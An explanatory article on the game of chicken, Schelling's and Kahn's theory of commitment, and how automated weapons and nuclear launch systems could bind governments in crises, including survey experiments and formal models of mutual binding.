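# Mutual automated commitments and locked-in collision in military crises

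## Chicken and the advantage of being unable to swerve

In a military crisis, a locked-in collision is a fight that neither side wants at the time but that follows from commitments both sides made earlier. A commitment is an act by which a side removes its own later options, or makes them very damaging to use, to change what the other side does. An army makes one when it burns the bridge behind it, and a government makes one when it hands a response over to forces that will act on a set signal without a further human decision. The game of chicken, from game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), shows why some strategists have wanted to give up options in a crisis, and why it can end so badly when both sides do it.

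The game of chicken takes its name from a dare among American drivers. Two cars head for each other on a narrow road, and whoever pulls over is "chicken". According to *Games of Chicken from Hot Rodders to Politicians*, newspaper stories about delinquents and the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where the cars race toward a cliff instead, made the phrase so familiar that people began using it for the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell objected that people call the boys who play chicken decadent, though the boys risk only their own lives, yet praise their own side's statesmen as wise and courageous for playing it with the lives of hundreds of millions.

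### The game and its equilibria

Each side can hold its course or yield. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A holds** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The unit is the loss from yielding alone, so that loss equals 1. The loss from a crash, written C, is 10. Any C greater than 1 gives a game of Chicken, because each side still prefers yielding to crashing.

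Holding makes sense only against an opponent who will probably yield. Suppose A thinks B will hold with probability p. A's expected payoff is then (1 − p) × 1 − 10p, or 1 − 11p, from holding and −p from yielding. These are equal when p is 0.1, so A should yield if it thinks B is more than 10% likely to hold, and hold if less. More generally, if a crash has a payoff of −C, the threshold is 1/C.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has three. In two of them, one side holds and the other yields; the yielding side gets −1, but it would get −10 if it held instead. The third is mixed, with both sides choosing at random. Each holds with probability 1/C, here 10%, which makes holding and yielding equally good for the other. Both then yield 81% of the time, one side wins 18% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time. Each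 side's expected payoff is −0.1, which comes entirely from the crash (1% of −10) because the gains from winning and the losses from yielding cancel out.

In the model, a worse crash makes the game safer. With C at 100, each side holds only 1% of the time, they crash once in 10,000 meetings, and each expects a payoff of −0.01. This is roughly the argument for nuclear deterrence, and it depends on both sides keeping the true C in mind. Herman Kahn, a physicist who became one of the best-known American nuclear strategists, doubted that they would. In a passage quoted in the New York Review of Books' 1965 review of his *On Escalation*, Kahn warned that after a while the danger of war may look less real than the gains and prestige at stake, and that war from chicken "being played once too often" may be very probable. The table gives some idea of how much this matters. If two governments come to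 act as though C were 2, each holds half the time and they crash in a quarter of their crises, though each crash does as much damage as before. If every crisis carried an independent 1% risk of a crash, at least one crash in 69 crises would be as likely as not.

The mixed equilibrium is less useful as a forecast, though, than as a baseline for how much two sides stand to lose when nothing indicates which should give way. If A's loss from a crash rises to 100 while B's stays at 10, A holds 10% of the time in equilibrium and B only 1%. Few people would expect a real government to hold firm more often because it had more to lose.

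The usual military example of chicken is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States demanded their removal. Each government wanted the other to back down, but either would have lost far more in a nuclear war than by backing down. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the crisis as brinkmanship on both sides, in which each government raises a risk of disaster that it does not fully control and waits for the other to back down. Their results suggest that the crisis came very close to the brink of nuclear war.

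The table is the same for both sides, so it doesn't determine who should yield in a case like this. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling, then an economist at Yale, asked which of two dynamite trucks should back up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver will back up only if he believes the other won't, and that belief depends on what the other driver expects the first to do. Schelling concluded that if the logic of the situation contains no answer, one should look for it in the tactics.

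### Throwing out the steering wheel

The best-known tactic for playing chicken is in Kahn's *On Escalation*. The Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* reprints the passage. Kahn's "skillful" player gets into the car drunk, throws whisky bottles out of the window to make the drunkenness obvious, and wears very dark glasses. Once the car is at high speed, the player pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window too.

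The image of a drunk driver in dark glasses who throws away the steering wheel should be credited to Kahn, even if somebody told a version of it before 1965. Writers often credit Schelling instead, including Payne in *AI Arms and Influence* and the South China Morning Post in its tribute after Schelling's death, *Thomas Schelling, master of game theory, saved world from nuclear apocalypse*. The mistake is understandable because Schelling supplied the reasoning. But the driver in his 1956 essay speeds up until stopping is impossible, and wins the road if the other driver realises it. Russell's passage has two cars and a white line, and both drivers keep their steering wheels.

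If A throws out its steering wheel in plain sight of B, A can only hold, and B must choose between −1 for yielding and −10 for crashing. B yields. A gets +1 and B gets −1, whereas each could expect −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. Their combined payoff rises from −0.2 to 0 because the 1% chance of a crash is gone. A successful one-sided commitment is therefore good for the pair as a whole but leaves B worse off.

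Losing the steering wheel helps A only through its effect on B's choice. It doesn't make A's car faster or heavier or give A new information, and a driver alone on the road would gain nothing from it. The tactic therefore depends on several things being true of B as well as of A.

Throwing out the wheel helps A only if B sees it in time. Suppose A does it without B seeing, and B still holds course 10% of the time. A's average result is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, the same as before. The chance of a crash rises from 1% to 10%, and B's expected result falls from −0.1 to −1.9. Stanley Kubrick built the plot of *Dr. Strangelove* on this error. The Soviet Union switches on a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, plans to announce it a few days later, and is attacked before then. Payne compares a fully automatic military system to the car without a wheel and advises its owner to make sure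 the adversary knows the wheel is gone.

A's commitment works only if A cannot undo it. If B knows that A has a spare steering wheel under the seat, B can keep driving straight. A must then choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10), and will use the spare wheel to swerve.

Throwing out the steering wheel helps A only if B can still turn. If the cars are ten metres apart, or B has already thrown out its own wheel, A only gives up its last chance to avoid a crash. Kahn made it a condition of the trick that the other player is watching and not doing the same thing.

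Finally, A's commitment works only if B prefers yielding to crashing, and A may be wrong about that. Russell expected that statesmen who played Chicken often enough would one day find loss of face more dreadful than nuclear annihilation. If B's payoff for yielding were −12 instead of −1, B would hold course whether or not A had disabled its steering. A government that expects a coup or a firing squad after a retreat could well have a payoff that low. A cannot observe this payoff directly, and B has an incentive to exaggerate how bad yielding would be. Schelling warns that a side may commit itself to a position that goes beyond the other's ability to concede.

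### Schelling's paradox

Schelling's main example is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, as the seller knows. The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house, and shows the seller the contract. Buying at $16,001 would still bring a gain of $3,999 without the bet, but the forfeit turns it into a loss of $1,001, so the buyer would now rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the house sells for $16,000.

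The buyer has won by arranging to be punished for giving in. Schelling generalizes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and adds that weakness, by which he mostly means a lack of freedom to retreat, is often strength in bargaining. An American negotiator has a firmer position if Congress has fixed the terms by law and plainly cannot be reconvened before the talks end than if the negotiator may settle on any terms. Union leaders get the same effect when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the members would throw out any leader who settled for less than the union demanded.

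The house example also shows how such a commitment can fail. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell the house for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the third party accepts, the buyer is no longer committed. The seller may also be angry enough to refuse the sale out of spite. A commitment that the other side has not noticed or understood is, in Schelling's words, "a needless surrender of flexibility".

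Schelling explains commitment using a legal doctrine, the "last clear chance". One party to an accident may lose the ability to prevent it before the other does, and the party who could still have prevented it had the last clear chance. A commitment deliberately leaves the other side with that chance. Schelling's military example is a token force that could not escape if attacked. The force may be far too small to win, but deploying it makes it harder for a government to go back on its promise of full resistance.

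A side that threatens to fight back when attacked is mostly just informing its adversary of what it would want to do anyway. A driver who threatens to hold until the crash has no wish to carry out the threat, before the crash or after, and gains only if the other driver believes it. The driver therefore benefits from taking the decision out of their own hands. Schelling writes, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment". That holds for an adversary who has understood the threat and can still turn.

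It is harder to establish how often governments really do this. Schelling concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether somebody used the tactic by calculation, by instinct or by accident, and his examples illustrate its logic without counting successes and failures. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from Kahn's books, includes his remark that a reckless leader who can say "One of us has to be reasonable" and mean the other party has a very effective advantage, especially with thermonuclear weapons. Kahn called this class of tactics the "rationality of irrationality". He thought some versions were closed to his own country, because a democracy in an alliance of democracies could not get its way by looking insane. Democracies can still commit themselves in other ways, as Schelling's example of a negotiator with an absent Congress shows.

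Conversely, a side that everybody knows will swerve is in a poor position. Payne describes a self-driving concept car from Jaguar Land Rover with cartoon eyes that turn toward pedestrians at a crossing. He argues that without the eyes, people could be nearly certain that the car would stop, and would step out in front of it whenever they liked. He interprets the eyes as a way to restore some doubt.

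### Two games that resemble chicken

Whether throwing out the steering wheel helps depends on how the sides rank the four outcomes, and a small change in the ranking produces a different game. Two of these games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, often appear in writing about war. In the table, "hold" is the aggressive choice and "yield" is the restrained one.

| Game | A's ranking, best to worst | What B does if A visibly binds itself to hold |
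|---|---|---|
| Chicken | hold alone, both yield, yield alone, both hold | yields |
| Prisoner's dilemma | hold alone, both yield, both hold, yield alone | holds, as it would have anyway |
| Stag hunt | both yield, hold alone, both hold, yield alone | holds, though it might have yielded |

The prisoner's dilemma differs from chicken only in the order of the two worst results, with yielding alone worse than a clash. Each side therefore does better to hold firm whatever the other does, and both end up with a result they like less than mutual restraint. Kahn's argument against total disarmament, in the extracts that Wohlstetter collects from *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), has this structure, though Kahn does not name the game there. He argues that any of the nuclear powers could easily hide hundreds of bombs, and that a cheat would have an enormous advantage if the treaty broke down. So each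 has reason to hide some whether or not it expects the others to. A state gains nothing here by binding itself to cheat, but it would gain from an agreement that bound both sides and that both could check.

In the stag hunt, both sides like mutual restraint best. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter's only reason to leave is the fear that the others will. Kahn's military version is the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Two states both prefer peace, but if each can destroy most of the other's forces by striking first, a minor crisis or an accident may convince one that the other is about to attack and that it had better strike first.

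In chicken, the more aggressive B expects A to be, the less aggressive B wants to be. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. In the stag hunt they are strategic complements, because B wants to be more aggressive when it expects aggression from A. Governments in a crisis do not know for certain which game they are in, since that depends on how the other side ranks the outcomes. Kahn thought the easiest way to put an unintended strain on an enemy was to have a force that looks "trigger-happy", because the most likely reason for a Soviet attack was a belief that an American one was coming. A force that visibly cannot hold its fire may make an opponent give way in chicken, but in a stag hunt it gives the opponent a reason to shoot first.

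## Automated forces as a way of binding a state

A government can't give up its options as easily as a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, because the soldiers who would carry out its threat can usually receive a new order. It can get around this by making an automated commitment, which is carried out by a system that will act on a set trigger without a further human decision.

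An automated commitment has four parts. The trigger is the observed event that sets off the response, such as a ship crossing a line. The response is what the system then does. The authority is the permission the government gives the system in advance, including limits such as which targets it may attack and with how many missiles. The means of recall is how the government can stop the system after switching it on, such as by sending a coded radio signal.

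### An uncrewed picket

Suppose a government declares that no foreign warship may pass a line across a strait, and it stations uncrewed boats there. The navy has authorized the boats to fire two missiles at any foreign warship that crosses the line, without further approval. A coded satellite signal will make them hold their fire.

A foreign frigate heads for the line at 20 knots. If the government needs half an hour to learn of this, decide and get the signal through, it must start while the frigate is at least ten nautical miles away. Once the frigate is closer than that, the government can no longer stop the attack, although nobody has fired yet. The frigate's captain can still turn back for up to thirty minutes, and so has what Schelling calls the last clear chance.

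When the government loses its choice depends on how it can recall the boats. If it builds them without a receiver, it gives up the choice on the day it switches them on. If the other side jams the satellite link, the government loses the choice when the jamming starts, and may not know it. If a recall signal works in two seconds, the government keeps its choice until the frigate is almost on the line. But then it has hardly bound itself, because a captain who knows about the signal can sail on and expect the government to use it.

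Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, describes a compromise. A government that wanted to convince an ally it would not call off its weapons could program them to cut all contact with their commanders at the moment they begin to strike. The commanders could not then stop the response once it was triggered, but they could still switch the weapons off a day earlier if they saw an invasion coming and lost their nerve.

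Few real systems have all four parts in a form that binds their owners. Leys uses Human Rights Watch's scale, which sorts weapons by whether a person selects the targets, can only override the weapon, or does neither. The Phalanx, a gun that protects US Navy ships from incoming missiles, can fire without anyone's approval because the ship could be destroyed while waiting for it. Leys expects the power to override to become useless as fighting outpaces human reactions. Overrides can also fail when operators have time to use them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

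The best-known case is the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes as automatic and largely irrevocable. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives a more detailed account. Once Soviet commanders had activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. It then checked for a working link to the leadership and, if there was none, gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. On this account the trigger was automatic, but a person still had to launch the missiles, so Perimeter was not quite an automated commitment. People also choose to build such a system, switch it on and not override it.

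### Bluffs, promises, tripwires and accidents

A bluff is a threat that a government would not carry out. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) uses a standard test for whether a threat is a bluff. A government is willing to fight if wv − c is above zero, where w is its chance of winning the war, v is the value of what the two sides are disputing, and c is the cost of the war. If w is 0.5, v is 10 and c is 8, fighting is worth −3, and the threat is a bluff. With a working automated commitment, this calculation no longer matters once the trigger occurs, because the boats fire even if the government would by then prefer that they didn't.

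A government can still bluff at an earlier stage by lying about having automated anything. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think such a claim would be extremely hard to check. A state is unlikely to show an enemy the source code of its launch system, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation brings an advantage in a crisis, a state has a reason to fake it and avoid the danger of actually automating.

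A public promise leaves the choice with the government but makes breaking the promise more painful. A leader who threatens war on television and then backs down will look weak at home and abroad. Political scientists call this kind of commitment tying hands. Suppose the embarrassment lowers the leader's payoff in the game of chicken by e, so that yielding to an opponent who holds brings −1 − e instead of −1. With a crash at −10, the leader will still yield unless e is greater than 9. A public promise therefore works like a lost steering wheel only for a leader who finds humiliation nearly as bad as the crash. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with promises to hold back rather than threats, concludes that the damage to a country's reputation is probably too small to make such promises credible on its own.

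A tripwire force is a token force like the one in Schelling's example, stationed where an attacker would have to kill some of its soldiers. Their deaths are supposed to outrage the public at home and bring their country into the war. Unlike an automated commitment, a tripwire leaves the government to decide whether to fight after the soldiers die. Reiter and Poast, in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, find that small tripwire forces are surprisingly bad at deterring attack. An attacker may expect to take the territory it wants before reinforcements can arrive. Their research article, *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), advises governments that send troops abroad to send enough to change the local balance of power. The same objection applies to a picket of missile boats that could sink only one of an enemy's twelve frigates.

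In an accident, the system responds although the event its owners intended it to respond to has not happened. It would be an accident if the picket fired on a ferry, but not if it fired on a warship that crossed the line, even if every minister regretted it by then. Automation makes such accidents harder to catch. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, took it for a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. The false alarm would have triggered a fully automated response.

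### The Estonia experiments

There is almost no historical evidence on whether automated threats work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the evidence on how militaries will build AI into their nuclear systems as nascent at best. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments instead, and registered their predictions beforehand.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning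 systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is on.

The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also rated their support for Britain joining in with missiles or strike aircraft, which measures how well the threat works. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the preprint of the same study, also reports that everyone first read a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons.

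The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, about 400 for each of the two nuclear threats. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It made the test harder by leaving out the statements that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used the softer wording with 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both nuclear threats in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with leaving the launch to Putin.

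| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | higher | no significant difference | higher |
| 117 MPs | no significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | higher: about 9 points less support for crossing the line | no significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

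In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". Even in the first study, 42% to 47% of participants supported crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support partly to NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, and partly to a belief that Russia was bluffing.

For the MPs, stating a nuclear threat openly mattered more than automating it. Their average opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale, was 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after the nuclear threat under Putin's control and 3.0 after the automated one, so roughly two-thirds of the increase came from stating the nuclear threat openly. That step accounted for an even larger share of the rise in their estimates of the risk, which went from 34.3% to 38.5% and then to 39.1%.

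The MPs' answers also fit the theory badly. A lost steering wheel is supposed to work by convincing the other driver that the car won't turn, but the MPs became more willing to back down without becoming more convinced that Russia would launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and may have wanted to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. If the second explanation is right, automation helps the side making the threat by giving the other side an excuse to back down, not by showing commitment. The excuse might work even if few people believed the system was real.

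Automated threats also provoked a backlash against Russia, though its size depended on the comparison. Schwartz and Horowitz found that the public saw Russia as more threatening after an open nuclear threat, automated or not, than after the vague warning. Participants were also more willing to increase military spending significantly and less willing to support nuclear disarmament. Automating an open threat produced no significant further backlash. Threat perceptions were already high and support for disarmament already low after any open threat, which left little room for a difference. A leader who has already openly threatened nuclear war therefore loses little by automating the threat, at least in foreign opinion. A leader who has only hinted at nuclear war faces a larger backlash, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that leaders often hesitate to make explicit threats. The backlash also takes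 effect later than the benefit, because a rival's larger defence budget takes years to produce weapons. The MPs did not answer the questions on spending and disarmament.

The experiments told participants as a fact that the automated system existed and was running, whereas a real government would have the harder task of persuading a suspicious opponent. Participants also faced no pressure from allies or incoming missiles. Each MP saw the automated and human-controlled threats side by side, so some may have noticed which feature the researchers were changing, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds little distortion from this.

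All of this evidence comes from scenarios in which only Russia automates its response, while Britain and its allies remain free to choose. The results therefore bear on whether a state that automates its response can frighten one that hasn't. They don't show what would happen if Britain had automated its response too, or whether British participants would have wanted that.

### Machines that nobody mourns

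An older line of argument suggests that uncrewed forces should make a threat weaker. Leys quotes Schelling's view that American troops stationed with allies contribute mainly because "they can die heroically", which makes it hard for their government to stay out of the war. Losing robots doesn't create the same pressure. In one of Leys's five imagined crises, Congress presses the Pentagon to replace American soldiers on the border between the two Koreas with robotic sentries. The sentries might fight just as well, but if North Korea destroyed them, an American president could do nothing and suffer much less political damage. South Korea might then have less trust in the American promise to defend it, and build up its own forces or even develop nuclear weapons.

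Leys sees two ways for the United States to repair the promise. It could keep the soldiers there and use the machines to support them. Or it could program weapons near the border to strike North Korea automatically once enough North Korean troops had crossed. Leys warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could trigger these weapons and start a war that nobody had chosen.

A threat is believable if a bluffing government would not have been willing to bear the cost of making it. A government can bear that cost in advance, for example by moving an army, and this is called a sunk cost. Sterbenz and Trager argue that machines make such a move cheaper, so it shows less about the government's resolve. War between two countries that can do each other great damage remains destructive however cheap the machines are, and sending some drones toward a nuclear power does little to show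 a willingness to accept that damage. They therefore expect autonomous weapons to have a relatively small effect on how equal powers threaten each other. They think putting soldiers at risk will become a stronger signal as it becomes rarer.

They expect something different when a strong state with autonomous weapons faces a weak one without them. Suppose the strong state has a 0.9 chance of winning something worth 2, but would suffer losses of 3 in the war. Fighting is worth −1.2, so a threat would be a bluff. If machines reduce the losses to 1, fighting is worth 0.8. The weak state can see this and has good reason to believe the threat, even though the strong state has sacrificed nothing to make it. Strong states may then start to threaten others over matters they used to leave alone. In a similar case from Leys, aircraft without pilots make it less risky for a president to promise air strikes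 if a dictator attacks a refugee camp.

There is some evidence that governments react less strongly to losing machines. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, uses wargames and survey experiments, among other evidence, to argue that drones make the use of force more frequent but less likely to grow into a wider conflict. Leaders are less likely to escalate after an attack on a drone than after an attack on a crewed aircraft or ship. Leys imagines the same pattern in a scenario over the South China Sea, in which an uncrewed American aircraft rams a Chinese drone to protect a piloted fighter. Both sides then send more uncrewed patrols, but no pilot has died for either side to avenge.

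This argument is persuasive for machines that wait for orders, but it applies only in part to machines that act without them. "Uncrewed" and "automated" are separate properties. A warship with 200 sailors aboard could have a gun that fires on its own, and an uncrewed boat might wait for an officer's order before doing anything. A government that sends cheap boats under its own control shows little willingness to suffer. If it cannot recall them, its willingness no longer matters to the ship that is about to cross the line. The disagreement then depends on whether the other side believes the boats cannot be recalled.

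The size of the automatic response matters too. The picket commits the government only to firing two missiles. After that, ministers can fight on or apologise, as in an ordinary crisis, but only their opponent has lost sailors. In the Estonia scenario the automatic response is a nuclear weapon, so most of the disaster comes with the first step. Results about nuclear threats may therefore apply poorly to uncrewed boats. An opponent could also sink the boats before crossing the line, with less risk of retaliation than if they had crews, if Lin-Greenberg is right.

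A government can also automate its signals and leave the decision to attack with people. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes algorithms that would assess a state's resolve and carry out costly actions to show it.

### Calling the machines off

Leys's two remaining crises concern what happens after an autonomous weapon has fired. In the first, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several prominent politicians, and Russia says that its autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, which nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action. The United States would like to avoid this, and the possibility of an accident lets it call for inspections instead. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." He admits that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway and retaliate to protect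 their credibility.

An excuse of this kind could save lives in a crisis that has already gone wrong, but it could also make such crises more common. It reduces the expected damage from a crash, and in the game of chicken each side holds course more often when a crash would do less damage.

In the second crisis, the two sides' automated triggers interact. An uncrewed American aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and shoots first. The clash destroys both machines, and without their logs nobody can establish why either acted as it did. In the war that follows, each side destroys much of the other's communications. The United States has already sent out a few autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but the submersibles are out of contact, and one sinks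 a Chinese cruiser during the talks. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the rest until they rebuild their satellite network, and China leaves the negotiations.

Leys presents these crises as illustrations, not forecasts. The last one still shows a weakness in the simple version of the steering-wheel tactic. Schelling held that a threat works only alongside an assurance, so the other side must believe both that it will suffer if it crosses the line and that it will be safe if it doesn't. A government that gives up the ability to recall its forces makes its threat more believable, but it can no longer promise to stop.

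## Two sides that bind themselves at the same moment

In the Estonia experiments only Russia automated its threat, but two governments could each build such a system and might not learn of each other's until both were running. In the strait, for example, one government might build its picket boats without a receiver in the same month that its neighbour programs uncrewed warships to sail through on a fixed date and sink anything that fires on them. Adding one stage to the game of chicken gives a rough idea of how easily this could happen.

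### A binding stage before chicken

Before they play chicken, each side now either binds itself to hold or waits, without seeing the other's choice. Binding in this model always succeeds, is permanent and carries no penalty of its own, although real commitments may fail. Each side then sees whether the other has bound itself, and they play chicken as before, with a loss of 10 from a crash, except that a bound side must hold.

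If A binds itself and B waits, B sees this and yields. If both bind, they crash. If both wait, they play ordinary chicken, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium.

| | B waits | B binds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, +1 |
| **A binds** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

From best to worst, A ranks the outcomes as binding alone, both sides waiting, waiting while B binds, and both sides binding. This ranking defines chicken, so the binding stage is itself a game of chicken. The power to bind only moves the contest earlier, because the sides now have to work out which of them will bind.

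In two of the equilibria one side binds and the other waits, and in the third each side binds at random. Suppose B binds with probability b. A's expected payoff is (1 − b) − 10b from binding and −b − 0.1(1 − b) from waiting. These are equal when b is 11/101, or about 10.9%, and A's expected payoff is then −0.198. For any crash cost C, this probability is (C + 1)/(C² + 1).

Both sides then bind, and so collide, 1.2% of the time. Both wait 79.4% of the time and crash in 1% of those cases, which adds 0.8 percentage points. The total chance of a collision is therefore about 2.0%, compared with 1% without the binding stage. Each side's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2, although either side would gain 1.1 if it alone could bind.

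Collision becomes more likely if two sides that have both waited get another chance to bind before they play. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of a collision is 2.9% with two such rounds and 8.0% with ten. As the number of rounds grows, this chance approaches 10% and each side's expected payoff approaches −1, which it could have had by yielding at the start.

These figures depend on what the sides do if neither binds. If they always settle, so that each gets 0, the binding stage has the same payoffs as the original game, so each side binds 10% of the time and they collide 1% of the time. A reliable settlement would prevent every crash between sides that had waited, but both sides could still bind.

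Or everyone may expect A to win if neither side binds, perhaps because A already occupies the disputed territory. A then has nothing to gain by binding, since it gets +1 anyway if B waits. B would get −1 by waiting, so B binds and A has to yield. The power to bind is most useful to the side that expects to lose if neither side binds.

The sides can also be wrong about each other. If each is certain that the other will wait, both bind themselves and they collide every time.

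| What the sides do | Chance that each binds | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium of chicken, with no binding stage | none | 1% |
| Mixed equilibrium with one binding stage, then ordinary chicken | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Mixed equilibrium with one binding stage, and unbound sides always settle | 10% | 1% |
| One side binds and the other correctly expects it to | 100% for one, 0% for the other | 0% |
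| Each side wrongly expects the other to wait | 100% | 100% |

The payoffs are invented, so these percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any real crisis. Every row with a binding stage has the same payoff from a crash and the same power to bind, so the range from 0% to 100% comes entirely from changes in what the sides expect of each other.

*Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) contains the closest published model. Each player either commits to an action in the first period or waits, and a player who waits sees what the other has done. The paper proves that a mixed equilibrium can survive this choice of timing only if neither player would gain from moving first. In chicken both would gain, so the mixed equilibrium with its 1% crash risk does not survive. If A expected B to commit at random to holding or yielding, A would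 prefer to wait and respond to B's action. But if A is going to wait, B does better by committing to hold.

The two equilibria in which one side wins do survive, but neither is very stable because the loser would have been better off moving first. Van Damme and Hurkens point out that most games, including chicken, have no equilibrium in which both players are content not to have moved first.

### Letters that cross in the post

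In this model, two sides act "at the same moment" if each acts before learning what the other has done, even if the acts are days or months apart. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as final. If a buyer and a seller bargain face to face there, whoever says the words first wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it.

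Schelling then had them bargain by letter, where an offer binds its author once signed. Suppose the buyer signs an offer of $16,000 on Monday, and the seller signs a demand for $19,000 on Tuesday. The letters cross in the post and arrive on Thursday. Each side has bound itself to a price that the other can no longer accept, so there is no sale, even if both would have preferred either price to no deal. It made no difference that the seller signed a day later, because the buyer's letter hadn't arrived.

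Two commitments can therefore collide if the gap between them is shorter than the time the second side takes to learn of the first. If a government needs six months to discover that its rival has switched on an automated system, it can bind itself during those months without knowing that its rival has already done so. Secrecy lengthens this period, and so does a government's habit of dismissing its rival's announcements as bluffs.

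Schelling noticed that a side may benefit from being unable to receive messages, as long as the other side knows it. Committing first can't deter a side that won't hear about the commitment, so the other side knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate. But if neither side can receive messages, each has the same reason to expect restraint from the other, and both may bind themselves.

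### Which equilibria survive

The binding stage in chicken offers only two choices. A general who burns the bridge behind an army has ruled out retreat but can still decide how to fight. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies this broader kind of commitment. Two players each rule out some of their options at the same time, see what the other has ruled out, and then choose from what is left.

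They prove that every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium outcome when both players can bind themselves in this way. In the proof, each player commits to the single action it would take in the equilibrium. Neither can then do better by changing its commitment, because its action was already its best reply to the other's. In chicken, A can bind itself to hold while B binds itself to yield, and neither regrets its choice given the other's.

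Their theorem covers games in which each player chooses a point along a line, such as a tax rate, and only strategies that involve no random choice, called pure strategies. *Commitment games* (Renou 2009) studied two-stage games of the same kind, and according to *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii 2022), the result also holds for games with a limited list of options, such as holding and yielding. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen 2025) states that the commitments must be certain to succeed, free to make and permanent. It describes the result as covering any equilibrium, but the result can't cover the mixed equilibrium of chicken, because van Damme and Hurkens's result rules that equilibrium out.

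Bade and colleagues also prove that in any outcome the players can reach this way, at least one of them is making its best reply to the other. This rules out a collision in chicken, because each side would rather have yielded. A side that foresaw the crash would have kept its ability to turn. The result also rules out both sides yielding, since each would rather have held. With pure strategies, perfect commitment therefore leaves chicken with the same two outcomes as before, in which either A or B wins.

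The theorem is a problem for the claim that mutual commitment makes collision likely, because the power to bind does not by itself produce a collision between two sides that correctly anticipate each other. But the theorem gives no probabilities, and it doesn't help the sides choose between the two equilibria. A prefers one and B the other, and if each acts on the equilibrium it prefers, both bind and they collide.

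The theorem also depends on its conditions. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, made each commitment slightly costly, let the players keep committing for as many rounds as they liked, and allowed them to give up the power to commit. The old equilibria do not always survive these changes. In a stag hunt, only the equilibrium both players like best survives, and they reach it without anyone committing to anything. This is partly because once one player has committed to a single action, the other can avoid the cost by staying free, so the two can no longer lock themselves into the bad equilibrium together. The power to bind themselves to restraint could therefore help two governments in a stag hunt, where each would prefer peace but fears attack.

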